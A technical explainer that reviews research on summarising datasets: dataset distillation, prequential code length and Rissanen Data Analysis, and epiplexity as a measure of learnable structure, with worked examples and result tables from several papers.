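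2. Measure its loss on real images.
3. Work back through the training steps to find out how each pixel of each synthetic image affected that loss.
4. Change every pixel slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

Like MAGIC, this requires differentiating through a whole training run, which takes so much computation that later distillation methods use easier targets. Some optimise the synthetic images to match the gradients that real images produce, some to match the path that the parameters take when training on real images, and others to match the features that a network computes from real images.

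Given the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, the model with a single parameter fits their mean, 4. A synthetic dataset containing only 4 gives the same fit, as does one containing 0 and 8. Neither shows that three of the original numbers are close together and the fourth is far away. The summary also depends on the model, since one that fits the median would give a value between 2 and 3 on the original numbers but 4 on the dataset containing only 4.

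A code table has to encode every item in every record, so whatever the patterns miss adds bits. Distillation has no penalty for losing anything in the data that doesn't affect the loss. The synthetic set can also take many bits to store. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, and sending their labels without a model takes about 166,000 bits. A set of 100 synthetic images of the same size, at 8 bits per colour value, takes about 2.5 million bits.

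### What distilled images retain

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *What is Dataset Distillation Learning?*, examined sets of 100 images that four methods had distilled from CIFAR-10. The images look little like photographs, and some of their pixel values lie outside the range possible for a real image. When the researchers clipped these values to the normal range in one method's images, the accuracy of a network trained on those images fell from 58% to 44%.

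Networks trained on real photographs could recognise the classes of most distilled images, so the distilled images have something in common with real ones. But they work differently as training data. Adding 2 to 50 real photographs per class to the ten distilled ones sometimes made the network less accurate, whereas more real data clearly helped a network trained only on photographs.

Yang and colleagues investigated what the distilled images had retained by comparing networks trained on them with two kinds of network trained on real photographs. One kind had trained on all the photographs but stopped early, and the other had trained for longer on a random 0.5% to 5% of them. When accuracy was similar, the networks trained on distilled images made predictions more like those of the networks that stopped early.

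Two other tests support this. A network training on real photographs stopped getting better at recognising the distilled images after about 150 steps, while its accuracy on real test images was still rising. For two of the four methods, the loss on the distilled images became nearly flat within 300 steps, or about one and a half passes through the data, so further training on them would have changed the network little. The curvature results for the other two methods were too erratic to interpret. Distilled images thus seem to contain mainly what a network learns first, which would make them a poor guide to the rare or difficult cases that networks tend to learn later.

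*Dataset Distillation Efficiently Encodes Low-Dimensional Representations from Gradient-Based Learning of Non-Linear Tasks* (2026) finds through theoretical analysis that distilled data can efficiently encode the few features that gradient-based training extracts for a task. This explains how so few examples can train a useful model, but the distilled data may omit features that are irrelevant to the task.

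### Reading a single distilled image

Yang and colleagues had only 100 training images, so they could measure leave-one-out effects exactly by retraining. They checked which real test photographs each distilled image had helped the network classify. One distilled car mainly helped with yellow cars, and another with cars in car parks or garages. Some distilled planes helped with military aircraft. The effects were similar when they repeated the training with a different random seed.

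The individual distilled images therefore carry more information than their class labels. However, the researchers chose the descriptions after looking at the photographs that the distilled images had helped most, so some of the matches may be coincidences. A person also can't see "yellow cars" in the distilled image and has to look through the real photographs to find that meaning, which a summary was supposed to make unnecessary.

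### The same dataset through different models

More recent distilled images are easier to recognise. Cazenavette and colleagues trained only a linear classifier on features from large pretrained vision models. Their method creates one image per class, adjusting it so that the gradient it produces for a random linear classifier points in the same direction as the gradient from real images. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet-1k (1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes) for three of these vision models.

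| Training images | DINO-v2 | CLIP | MoCo-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One distilled image per class | 75.0% | 63.0% | 63.2% |
| The real image closest to the class average | 69.5% | 53.9% | 57.4% |
| A random real image per class | 50.3% | 31.7% | 38.8% |
| All 1.3 million images | 83.0% | 78.7% | 76.5% |

Reaching 75% with 1,000 images is impressive, but DINO-v2 already contains much of the knowledge needed. One well-chosen real photograph per class reaches 69.5%, and anyone can see what it shows. The distilled images also aren't typical of their classes. In a test on ten kinds of fruit, their features often lay at the outer edge of the class, probably because exaggerated features help tell classes apart.

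The clearest evidence that such a summary also describes the model comes from Spawrious, a dataset of four dog breeds. In the training photographs, each breed has its own background, such as forests for bulldogs and deserts for corgis. The test photographs pair them differently. The images distilled with DINO-v2 show recognisable dogs, while those distilled with MoCo-v3 show almost only backgrounds. Classifiers trained on all the real photographs reached 78% accuracy on the test photographs with DINO-v2 and only 36% with MoCo-v3. Both the dogs and the backgrounds predict the labels in the training data, and each set of distilled images shows which of the two its model relied on. The images can therefore help explain why a classifier fails, but someone who saw only the DINO-v2 images could easily miss that the backgrounds also predict the breeds.

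### Covering the data instead of training a classifier

In *Dataset Distillation via Drifting*, Cazenavette, Quan and colleagues (2026) changed the objective so that the synthetic images represent the whole range of a class. Their method pulls each synthetic image towards real images and pushes it away from other synthetic ones. It measures distances between features from a pre-trained model and uses no classifier.

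They also measured coverage, the share of real images with a synthetic image nearby. A synthetic image counts as nearby if it is closer to the real image than that image's fifth-nearest real neighbour. On ImageNet-1k with ten images per class, earlier methods that start from random noise covered at most 9.7% of the real images, and those that start from real photographs covered at most 36.5%. The new method covered 77% to 83% even when it started from noise.

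High classification accuracy is weak evidence that a synthetic set represents its source, because two sets with similar accuracy can differ a lot in coverage. In one test, each test photograph was given the label of its nearest synthetic image. With images from RDED, an earlier method that uses patches of real photographs, 70.2% of the labels were correct. The new method scored 69.9% when it also started from real photographs. But by the same feature model, RDED's images covered only 23.3% of the real data, while the new method's covered 79.9%.

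The coverage figures are somewhat generous, because they count ten random crops of each synthetic image as well as the image itself. They also depend on the model that supplies the features. When Cazenavette and colleagues used MoCo-v3 both to create the images and to measure them, coverage rose to 91.9%. When they distilled photographs of monarch butterflies with seven different models, each model produced butterflies in a different style.

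## Measuring which information helps to predict a dataset's labels

Someone with a set of film reviews labelled positive or negative may want to know whether word order matters for the labels, or whether the adjectives alone would be enough. A short summary of the dataset doesn't directly show this. One way to find out is to count how many bits it takes to encode the labels with and without that information. The count usually relies on prequential coding, in which a model learns from the labels already sent, so later labels take fewer bits.

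### Sending labels one at a time

Suppose Alice wants to send Bob the labels of a dataset, and both of them already have the inputs. They also share an untrained model, a training procedure and a random seed, so the same data always gives them the same trained model. They proceed like this:

1. Alice encodes the first label using the untrained model's probabilities and sends it.
2. Bob has the same model, so he can decode the label.
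3. Both of them train the model on the first input and its label.
4. Alice encodes the second label using the new model's probabilities, and they continue in this way to the last label.

The total code length is

L = Σᵢ −log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θᵢ₋₁),

where yᵢ is the label of input xᵢ and θᵢ₋₁ are the parameters after training on the first i − 1 examples.

Suppose a model predicts four yes-or-no labels and, before seeing each one, gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. Encoding the labels then takes 1, 1, 0.32 and 0.15 bits, or about 2.5 bits in total, compared with 4 bits if the model gave every answer a probability of 0.5. Confident mistakes add many bits. If the model had given the correct answer for the last label a probability of only 0.01, that label alone would have taken 6.6 bits and the total would have been about 9.

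Alice never sends any parameters, but Bob ends up with the trained model because he trains it himself. The bits needed to learn the model are included in the bits Alice sends for the labels, mostly the early ones, which the model cannot yet predict well.

### Blocks and learning curves

Retraining after every label would take almost 60,000 training runs for MNIST. In *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, Blier and Ollivier (2018) needed only 13 because they retrained after 8, 16, 32 labels and so on, doubling up to 32,768. Alice encodes the first 8 labels by treating every class as equally likely, then encodes each later block with a model trained on all earlier blocks.

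Block-wise coding usually makes the message a little longer, because the model that predicts a label hasn't been trained on earlier labels in the same block. With blocks of two in the example above, the model predicting the fourth label would have been trained on two labels instead of three. If that model gave the label a probability of 0.8, the total would rise from 2.47 to 2.64 bits.

*Sequential Learning Of Neural Networks for Prequential MDL* (Bornschein, Li and Hutter, 2022) presents a method that is more computationally efficient, for most computing budgets, than retraining a network from scratch for each block of examples. The method is to keep training a single network as new examples arrive, mixing in old ones. With a very large budget on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, retraining from scratch still gave a shorter code.

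The total code length is also the area under a learning curve that plots the number of bits needed to encode the next label against the number of labels the model has trained on. Suppose two models' losses each fall in a straight line from 1 bit per label to 0.1. If one model takes 1,000 labels to get there and the other takes 200 and then stays at 0.1, the faster one saves 360 bits over the 1,000 labels, although the finished models are equally good.

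### True and random labels

Blier and Ollivier wanted to know whether neural networks compress their training labels at all, given how many parameters they have. The table shows their results in bits.

| Code | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Blind guessing | 199,000 | 166,000 |
| Two-part code, 32 bits per parameter | over 8.6 million | over 428 million |
| Variational code | 24,100 | 89,000 |
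| Prequential code | 4,100 | 45,300 |
| Prequential code, switching between models | 4,050 | 34,600 |

The variational code describes a range of suitable values for each parameter instead of one exact value. It was the usual method at the time, but on MNIST it took about six times as many bits as the prequential code.

Large networks can do badly on the first few blocks because they overfit small amounts of data. On CIFAR-10, the best network beat blind guessing on new labels after about 1,000 examples, but its total did not catch up until 5,000. Switching to whichever model suits each block avoids most of this loss, which explains the last row of the table.

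A network can memorise random labels, so its accuracy on the training data doesn't show whether the labels are related to the images. Blier and Ollivier trained a small network on MNIST using the variational code, first with true labels and then with random ones. Encoding the true labels took fewer bits than blind guessing, and about half of those bits described the parameters. For the random labels, the code length settled at the same level as blind guessing, and the parameters contained no information.

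Prequential coding can't compress random labels either, because Alice has to encode each label before the model trains on it, and memorising the earlier labels doesn't help to predict the next one. Blier and Ollivier prove that hardly any set of random labels is noticeably compressible, even by a code that uses the images.

### Rissanen Data Analysis

Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *Rissanen Data Analysis*, used this code length to study datasets. Their method, named after Jorma Rissanen, counts a piece of information f as useful if supplying it shortens the code for the labels:

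L(labels | inputs, f) < L(labels | inputs).

The information can be something new, such as a hint, or something the analyst removes from the input and then restores, such as word order.

They shuffled each dataset and divided it into nine blocks. The first contained 64 examples, and the total number of examples grew by a constant factor with each additional block. For a dataset of 10,000 examples, this factor is about 1.9, so nearly half the labels are in the last block, and the model that encodes them has trained on about 5,300 examples. At each stage, they set aside 10% of the available examples to choose the training settings. They repeated everything with five random seeds, which changed both the order of the examples and the training.

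For most of the text datasets, they trained ten different models at each stage, ranging from a simple classifier that uses the words in a text but ignores their order to pretrained transformers such as RoBERTa and GPT-2. Alice picks whichever model gives the shortest code for the next block and sends Bob 3.3 bits to identify it. Choosing among models in this way makes the result less dependent on any one of them, and adds only about 27 bits over eight blocks.

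They first checked the method on CLEVR, a set of questions about computer-generated images of simple objects. Knowing how many cubes and spheres an image contains, for example, clearly helps to answer whether it has more cubes than spheres. Supplying the answers to such subquestions shortened the code for all three types of question tested. The reduction was largest for questions that compare two things, which can be answered from the subanswers without the image.

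The next dataset, HotpotQA, contains questions that are meant to require facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs, which the model has to find among ten. Researchers disagreed about whether splitting these questions into subquestions helps. Perez and colleagues used four automatic methods to write subquestions, had another model answer them and marked the paragraphs where it found the answers. All four methods shortened the code, and marking the two correct paragraphs shortened it most. Strictly speaking, the experiment shows that it helps to know which paragraphs to look in. The model that answered the subquestions had also trained on another question-answering dataset, and the code length doesn't include what it learned there.

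The task in e-SNLI is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "A man and woman dance alone" contradicts a sentence in which they are dancing in a crowd. People had marked the words that matter for each answer (the rationale) and written an explanation, here "Being in a crowd means not alone". Rationales and explanations both shortened the code considerably, but rationales shortened it more. Keeping only the marked words shortened it almost as much as marking them in the full text.

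The test measures how much a piece of information helps once someone has supplied it, not how hard it is to produce. These results therefore don't show that a model would benefit from writing its own explanations. The explanations justify the correct answer, so they can give it away. If f were the label itself, the code length would drop to almost zero.

### Word order and types of words

To measure the value of word order, Perez and colleagues shuffled the words of every input, then compared the labels' code length with a baseline that uses only how common each label is. On MNLI, a large dataset with the same task as e-SNLI, the code length was 75% of the baseline with shuffled words and 50% with the words in order. With three equally common labels, the difference is about 0.4 bits per label. On CoLA, where the task is to judge whether a sentence is acceptable English, the labels could not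 be compressed at all without word order.

Earlier studies concluded that good models hardly use word order on such tasks. They trained models on normal text and tested them on shuffled text, so the results show how those models handle unfamiliar input. A model may ignore word order even when it would help to predict the dataset's labels.

The words themselves still account for half of the saving on MNLI. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) used a related measure on SNLI, the dataset on which e-SNLI is based, and found that word identity provided most of the information that models could use. The two results are consistent, since word order can help to predict a dataset's labels even when many of them are predictable from the words alone.

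To measure how useful a type of word is, Perez and colleagues hid every word of that type, such as all the adjectives, and compared the code length with that after hiding the same share of words at random, to account for the number of words hidden. Adjectives were especially useful for SST-2, a set of film reviews, and verbs for CoLA. Nouns were less useful than random words on the datasets about whether one sentence follows from another. Logical words such as "not" and "every" mattered for MNLI, as one would expect.

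The method also revealed a difference that word counts would have missed. In SST-2, words from a list of feminine terms make up 2.7% of the text and words from a similar masculine list make up 2.2%, and the feminine words are spread evenly over positive and negative reviews. Yet hiding the masculine words lengthened the code more than hiding the feminine words did. Masculine words were more useful than random words, which were more useful than feminine words. Perez and colleagues call this gender bias. The code length doesn't show whether masculine words go with praise or criticism, or why they help, so someone would have to read the reviews to find out whether the difference is harmful.

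### What final accuracy can miss

Researchers more often test whether information is useful by training one model with it and one without it, then comparing their accuracy on held-out examples. This measures only the end of the learning curve. With enough data, the model without the information can often learn to do without it and reach the same accuracy.

On HotpotQA, the benefit of subquestions for a pretrained model first grew and then shrank as the model improved. Perez and colleagues suggest that the model must partly learn the task before it can use the marked paragraphs, and that it later learns to find the relevant text without the marks. Some earlier studies that found little benefit had tested only models trained on all the data.

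Bornschein and colleagues show the same effect in a case where the right answer is known. They made 100,000 images by laying three handwritten digits over one another in red, green and blue, and labelled each image with its red digit. Networks given only the red digit, the red and green digits, or all three ended up about equally accurate on held-out images, so accuracy did not clearly show which colours mattered. The code was about 430 bits shorter for the network given only the red digit, and most of the difference came from the first 2,000 or so examples.

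In this case extra information made the code longer. An ideal program could ignore the green and blue digits, but a network has to learn from the labels that they are irrelevant, and the mistakes it makes while learning this lengthen the code. A longer code therefore shows only that this learner did worse with the added information, not that the information is false or contradicts the rest.

### How far code length describes the dataset

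Perez and colleagues say that their method estimates "a property intrinsic to the dataset", unlike methods that examine a trained model. They acknowledge that the learner affects the absolute code length, so they compare only lengths obtained with the same learner.

The absolute code length depends on the learner, even when the labels stay the same. The CIFAR-10 labels took 45,300 bits to encode in 2018 and about 31,900 when Bornschein and colleagues encoded them in 2022, mostly because of better training. For ImageNet, the shortest code fell from 4.8 million bits in 2020 to 2.8 million. For *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang and colleagues trained 540 networks on samples of CIFAR-10 and subtracted each final network's training loss from its prequential code length. This difference had a correlation of 0.92 with the gap between training and test loss, so it contains a good deal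 of information about the network.

Comparing lengths under one learner removes some of this dependence. According to *Transformers for Supervised Online Continual Learning* (2024), a full description should also include the program that implements the model and its training, which gets longer if someone builds knowledge of the dataset into it. If Alice and Bob use the same program, one with the extra information and one without it, the program's length cancels out of the comparison.

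But the difference between the two lengths can also depend on the learner. An analyst who used only a classifier that ignores word order would find word order useless in every dataset. Pretraining matters too, since subquestions helped a pretrained model on HotpotQA less than one trained from scratch. If a pretrained model had already seen a dataset's labels, it could encode them in very few bits with or without a hint, so almost any hint would look useless. This is a concern for public datasets, which often end up in pretraining data.

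The problem arises because each measured length is an upper bound on the shortest possible one, and the difference between two upper bounds is not a bound on the difference between the shortest lengths. Suppose the shortest code takes 100 bits with or without a hint, and a particular learner needs 150 bits without it and 120 with it. The hint appears to save 30 bits, although an ideal code would gain nothing from it.

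In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) use prequential coding to study whether fine-tuning teaches a language model something new or brings out an ability it already had. They think the result should depend on the training procedure, because some procedures extract more from the same data, and they recommend keeping the procedure fixed when comparing datasets. The order of the examples also changes the code length, but with random shuffling it adds only noise, which Perez and colleagues reduce by averaging over five seeds.

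The amount of data can change which information looks most useful. In *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) encoded MNIST labels using three versions of the images. The table gives the code lengths in bits.

| Version of the images | First 60 labels | 31,936 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Features from a network trained on CIFAR-10 | 177 | 3,124 |
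| Raw pixels | 213 | 7,216 |
| Features from a network trained to compress and rebuild MNIST images | 135 | 7,067 |

With 60 labels, the features in the last row gave the shortest code. With 31,936 labels, those same features took more than twice as many bits as the features from the CIFAR-10 network. Raw pixels were at first worse than blind guessing, which takes only 199 bits for 60 labels.

Whitney and colleagues propose setting a target loss and counting only the bits by which the learner's loss exceeds it, until the learner reaches the target. With a target of 0.14 bits per label, the CIFAR-10 features took 376 bits and the pixels about 2,650, while the features in the last row never reached the target. With only 60 labels, none of the three reached it, so the result is that there is too little data to decide. Once the learner reaches the target, the result no longer depends on the size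 of the dataset, but it still depends on the learner. The dependence on size matters less to someone who only wants to describe one fixed dataset.

A large saving over the baseline is good evidence that the inputs contain information about the labels, because on average no code can save more bits than the inputs contain about them. The absence of a saving is only weak evidence that the information is missing, since the network may be unable to use it. For example, an encrypted message contains everything in the original, but a network that can't break the cipher would save no bits when given it as input.

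### Predicting which feature a network will use

Code length depends on the learner as well as the data, so it can help to predict what the learner will do. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) used it in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* to predict when a network would stop relying on a simple but unreliable feature. They coloured MNIST digits so that the colour partly predicted the label, which was whether the digit was below or above 5. The digit's shape is harder to learn than its colour but predicts the label more reliably.

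For each feature, they trained networks on data in which they had shuffled everything else. They estimated the fixed number of bits needed to learn the feature from the learning curve, and the number of bits then needed per label from held-out data. Suppose that colour takes 50 bits to learn and then 0.5 bits per label, while shape takes 1,000 bits to learn and then 0.1 bits per label. The totals for N labels are 50 + 0.5N and 1,000 + 0.1N, which are equal at N = 2,375. Colour gives the shorter code below that number of labels, and shape does above it. If the colours become noisier and take 0.6 bits per label, the switch comes earlier, at 1,900 labels.

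Marty and colleagues then trained ordinary networks on datasets of different sizes and recorded the size at which the networks began to rely more on the other feature. Across all the variations they tried, the predicted and observed sizes had a correlation of 0.976. The networks switched gradually, whereas the calculation assumes that a model uses one feature at a time.

In another version, each image also had a small watermark, which was difficult to learn but predicted the training labels better than the shape did. With enough data, the networks came to rely on the watermarks, even though these would be useless on images from elsewhere. The prediction was accurate here too, including the delay when there were more watermark patterns to learn. But the researchers designed these images so they could separate and shuffle each feature, which is much harder to do with ordinary photographs or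 text.

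## Separating a dataset's learnable structure from its noise

Code length can show whether a piece of information helps to predict labels, but it doesn't show how much of a dataset a model can learn. If a file of random access keys and a book each compress to 4 million bits, they contain the same amount of information by this measure. But a model trained on the keys learns nothing it could use on another file of keys, while a model trained on the book learns spelling, grammar and perhaps some facts, which also help with other books.

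Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, divide a dataset's total information into two parts. Epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity", is the number of bits of learnable structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from the dataset. Time-bounded entropy is the number of bits that remain unpredictable to the same observer.

### The shortest code under a compute limit

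The definition starts from the two-part code of MDL. Let X be a dataset drawn at random from some source, and let T be a limit on computing time. The only models allowed are programs that can, within this limit, compute the probability of any possible dataset and also generate random ones. Let P* be the program that minimises

|P| + E[−log₂ P(X)],

where |P| is the program's length in bits and E is the average over the datasets that the source could produce. The epiplexity S and the time-bounded entropy H are then the two parts of this shortest code:

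S = |P*| and H = E[−log₂ P*(X)].

For a million random bits, the best program is a very short one that gives every sequence the same probability. Epiplexity is then close to zero and time-bounded entropy is a million bits. For a sequence that only repeats 01, both are close to zero. A book has a lot of epiplexity because a longer program that captures grammar and vocabulary saves more bits in encoding the text than its extra length adds.

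MDL usually compares models for a fixed dataset. Epiplexity reverses this by fixing the computing budget and comparing datasets.

### Why the definition needs a compute limit

A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random seed into a long sequence that looks random. If it turns a secret 256-bit seed into a million bits, an observer with unlimited time could find the seed by trying all 2²⁵⁶ possibilities, so for that observer the sequence contains only 256 bits of information. No real computer could finish the search. A generator is good enough for cryptography only if no efficient program can tell its output from true randomness.

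Finzi and colleagues prove that for an efficient observer, the output of such a generator has almost the maximum time-bounded entropy, here nearly a million bits, and almost no epiplexity. This matches what a neural network would get from training on it. (The proof assumes that secure generators exist, as most cryptography does.)

Even with a time limit, the sequence would have low Kolmogorov complexity, because a program that contains both the generator and the seed is short and runs quickly. Epiplexity avoids this because the program must do well on average over all seeds, and writing one seed into it doesn't help with the others.

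The limit can also create structure. Finzi and colleagues trained transformers on cellular automata, rows of 0s and 1s in which a fixed rule sets each cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. The networks saw a row of 64 cells and had to predict it 48 steps later. They were tested on three rules that are equally short to write down. Under rule 15, which produces periodic patterns, they quickly learned to predict perfectly, so the data had little epiplexity or entropy. Under rule 30 they learned nothing, and nearly all the information counted as random. Under rule 54 they kept improving slowly, and the data had a lot of epiplexity.

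An observer without enough computing power to apply rule 54 step by step has to learn how the patterns move and collide, which takes a longer program than the rule itself. In a related experiment with rule 54, epiplexity rose with compute at first, then dropped abruptly once networks that worked through intermediate steps became the better choice. These networks had probably learned the rule itself. Finzi and colleagues expect such drops to be rare for natural data, where more compute should normally reveal more structure.

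### Estimating structure from a loss curve

Searching through all programs is impossible, so practical estimates use neural networks. Researchers train networks of several sizes on different amounts of data and look for the shortest two-part code within the compute limit. The difficulty is deciding how many bits a trained network contains.

The simpler estimate takes the prequential code length and subtracts the bits that the final network would need for the same data:

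S ≈ Σᵢ (ℓᵢ − ℓ_final),

where ℓᵢ is the loss on batch i before the network trains on it and ℓ_final is the final network's loss per batch. Suppose four batches take 8, 6, 5 and 5 bits, a total of 24. If the final network needs 5 bits per batch, it would encode all four in 20 bits, and these count as noise. The other 3 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 4 bits count as structure. On a graph, the structure is the area between the loss curve and a horizontal line at its final value. If every batch had taken 8 bits, the area would be zero and all 32 bits would be noise.

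The estimate isn't rigorous, for two reasons. First, the 24 and the 20 are both upper bounds, so their difference could be too high or too low, just like the apparent saving from a hint. Second, the subtraction relies on a theorem about Kolmogorov complexity, which sets no limit on decoding time. Even if a 4-bit description of the network exists, decoding it might take longer than the time limit allows.

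### Requential coding

Requential coding produces an actual code for a network. Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, start from the observation that a receiver doesn't need the exact training data to end up with a good model. Other data from a similar distribution would do, and can take far fewer bits to send. The procedure is as follows:

1. Alice and Bob start with identical copies of an untrained network, the student, and the same random seed. Alice also has a teacher, usually a second network that is training on the real data.
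2. The student generates a numbered list of candidate batches. Bob can generate the same list because he has the same student and seed.
3. Alice chooses one candidate, using a rule that makes the chosen batch a random draw from the teacher's distribution. She sends Bob its number.
4. Bob generates that batch, and both of them train their copies of the student on it.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 until training ends. Bob then has the trained student, although he never received the teacher or the real data.

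Each message takes about as many bits as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the teacher's probabilities Q and the student's probabilities P:

KL = Σₓ Q(x) log₂ (Q(x)/P(x)).

Suppose the next symbol is *a* or *b*. The student gives each a probability of 1/2, while the teacher gives 3/4 to *a* and 1/4 to *b*. The divergence is 0.75 × 0.585 − 0.25 × 1 = 0.19 bits, whereas sending one particular symbol with the student's probabilities would take 1 bit. When the teacher and student assign the same probabilities, the divergence is zero, however random the data. Every message has a small overhead, which is negligible for large batches. The estimate of epiplexity is the sum of the divergences over the whole training run.

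The divergence is roughly the gap between the two networks' losses on real data, which connects this estimate to the simpler one. If the student's losses are 8, 6, 5 and 5 bits and the teacher's loss is always 5, the gaps add up to 4 bits, as before. A teacher that learns alongside the student might have losses of 7, 5.5, 5 and 5. If the student still learned just as fast, the gaps would add up to only 1.5 bits. Finzi and colleagues found that the loss-curve estimate is usually several times larger than the requential one. The two estimates mostly rank similar datasets in the same order, though this isn't guaranteed.

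Sending a network this way would be impractically slow, because finding a suitable candidate takes about 2 to the power KL attempts, or 10³⁰ for a divergence of 100 bits. But researchers can measure the code's length without finding one, by drawing each batch directly from the teacher and recording the divergence. Qiu and colleagues estimate that this takes 2.33 times the computation of ordinary training.

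The code describes the student rather than the network trained on real data. It never gets shorter, even if the student later forgets some of what it learned. It also depends on the learner. Qiu and colleagues found that larger networks took fewer bits than smaller ones to reach the same loss. Even a rigorous code for one network is only an estimate of the dataset's epiplexity, because a program with a shorter total code could have a longer or shorter model part.

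### Text, chess and images

Finzi and colleagues used requential coding to compare web text (OpenWebText), online chess games and small images (CIFAR-5M), with 5 billion tokens of each. A token was one character of text or chess notation, or one greyscale pixel. The networks had up to 160 million parameters, and the compute limit was 6 × 10¹⁸ operations.

The images contained the most information in total but the least epiplexity. More than 99% of their information counted as random, such as the exact brightness of individual pixels. Text had the most epiplexity, followed by chess, but even text's epiplexity was a tiny fraction of its total information.

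Qiu and colleagues later added two controls, random strings and strings that repeat trivially. Both had little structure, images had much more and text had the most. Qiu and colleagues trained the networks for only one pass through the data to keep them from memorising random content. The full prequential code, without any subtraction, gave similar lengths for random strings, images and text.

For larger datasets, Finzi and colleagues combined the loss-curve estimate with published scaling laws, which predict a network's loss from its size and the amount of training data. With unlimited compute, their formula and constants give about 90 billion bits of structure for a trillion tokens of language and about 5 billion for a trillion pixels from 32 × 32 images. These figures also have the weaknesses of the loss-curve estimate.

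The comparison also depends on how the data is divided into tokens. Representing images with learned codes instead of pixels considerably raised their estimated epiplexity, probably because the network could then mainly model what the images show. The results fit the common observation that training on text helps with a wider range of tasks than training on images, but a ranking of a few datasets can't establish that epiplexity is the reason.

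### The order of a chess game

The chess experiment is a better test because it compares two versions of the same data. One version gave each game's moves and then the final board position, and the other gave the final position first. The two versions contain the same information for an observer with unlimited compute.

A network can work out a game's final position by following the moves, but predicting the moves from the final position is harder because the network has to infer how the pieces could have got there. When the position came first, the data had both higher time-bounded entropy and higher epiplexity, so it was harder to predict but the network learned more from it. The difference disappeared when the compute budget was small.

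Finzi and colleagues then fine-tuned a network of each kind on two new tasks, using 50,000 examples per task. The two networks were about equally accurate on difficult chess puzzles, but the network that had seen the position first was clearly better at judging which side was ahead and by how much. The version with the higher training loss therefore produced the more useful network, which comparing losses alone would not have shown.

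### Choosing and generating training data

If data with more structure makes models more useful, developers could choose training data for its structure. Finzi and colleagues re-examined an existing method, Adaptive Data Optimization (ADO), which favours the kinds of text on which the loss is falling fastest. In experiments with a model of 1.3 billion parameters and the Pile, a large text collection, ADO had given better results on other tasks than ordinary sampling. The data it selected also had higher epiplexity by the loss-curve estimate. This is almost guaranteed by the method, since choosing text on which the loss falls quickly tends to enlarge the area under the curve.

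Su, Potapczynski and colleagues tested the idea more directly in *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (August 2026). They first trained a separate model on each of the five largest parts of the Pile. Epiplexity had a correlation of 0.88 with average accuracy on seven other tasks, but five data points are weak evidence.

They then developed EpiSelect, which adjusts the mixture of training text during training. For each source of text, it fits a curve to the losses so far and predicts how much epiplexity another token would add. If the sources don't affect each other, this gain is α(L − ε), where L is the current loss, ε is the floor at which the curve flattens out, and α is how steeply the curve falls. With α = 0.3, a source with a loss of 3 and a floor of 2 has a gain of 0.3, while pure noise is already at its floor and has a gain of zero.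 EpiSelect samples more from sources with higher predicted gains.

The main test used the Common Pile, a collection of openly available text from 30 sources. The table shows average accuracy on ten tasks after training on 15 billion tokens.

| Selection method | 124 million parameters | 1.3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 42.2% |
| ADO | 39.4% | 42.8% |
| EpiSelect | 39.5% | 43.3% |

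For the smaller model, EpiSelect and ADO are effectively tied. The half-point lead for the larger model is small, though bigger than the variation between the three training runs. Su and colleagues avoided the Pile for this test because training on its largest part alone gave better results than ADO. This also weakens the earlier evidence from ADO, whose advantage on the Pile may have come mostly from how much data it drew from that part.

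EpiGen generates new training text instead of selecting it. A generator and a learner both start as copies of GPT-2. The generator writes a batch, the learner trains on it, and the generator receives a reward based on how much the learner's loss falls on all the text generated so far. Repetitive text soon brings little reward because the learner has nothing left to learn from it, and noise brings little because learning one random batch doesn't help the learner predict the others.

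Su and colleagues compared EpiGen with an unchanged generator and two other rewards. The table shows the learners' average scores on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, after fine-tuning. It also shows their perplexity (2 to the power of the average bits per token) on real web text, where lower is better.

| Source of the learner's extra training text | GLUE score | Perplexity on web text |
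|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 73.9 | 24.7 |
| Unchanged GPT-2 | 76.0 | 26.6 |
| EpiGen | 76.7 | 27.4 |
| Generator rewarded for predictable text | 75.9 | 32.9 |
| Generator rewarded for the latest batch only | 76.3 | 29.0 |

EpiGen raised the GLUE score by 2.8 points, but text from an unchanged GPT-2 accounts for 2.1 of them. Su and colleagues acknowledge that the gain isn't specific to EpiGen and that the differences between generators are small compared with the variation between runs. The learner also became slightly worse at predicting real text.

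The epiplexity reward kept the generated text closer to natural language than the other two rewards did. The generator rewarded for predictability became highly repetitive, and the one judged only on its latest batch drifted towards noise. So the experiment supports using epiplexity to stop a generator from degenerating, but it gives little evidence that more epiplexity makes generated text more useful.

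### Structure that doesn't help with the task

Epiplexity measures the amount of structure in data, regardless of its content. Finzi and colleagues warn that a model can learn a lot from high-epiplexity data without learning anything relevant to a particular task.

*A Controlled Counterexample to Strong Proxy-Based Explanations of OOD Performance* (Li, May 2026) built such a case. Each training sequence had a long background and a short ending. In some sequences, the last token of the ending showed whether two earlier tokens belonged to the same group, and in the rest it was random. Dataset A had a rich, highly regular background, but only 10% of its sequences followed the group rule. Dataset B had a simpler background, and 95% followed the rule.

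Li trained a small transformer on each dataset, froze it and trained a classifier on its activations to predict the last token. The test sequences had an altered background but the same rule. Li's measure of total structure ranked A above B in all three training runs, but B led to higher accuracy in two of them, by 25 and 47 percentage points. In the third, A was ahead by less than one point.

This comparison favours B, because most of the labels in A are random. But when Li trained and tested the classifiers only on sequences that follow the rule, B still gave higher accuracy in all three runs, by 2, 27 and 48 points. When both datasets followed the rule equally often, the average difference in accuracy almost disappeared, while A still scored much higher for structure. The background therefore raised the structure score without helping with the task.

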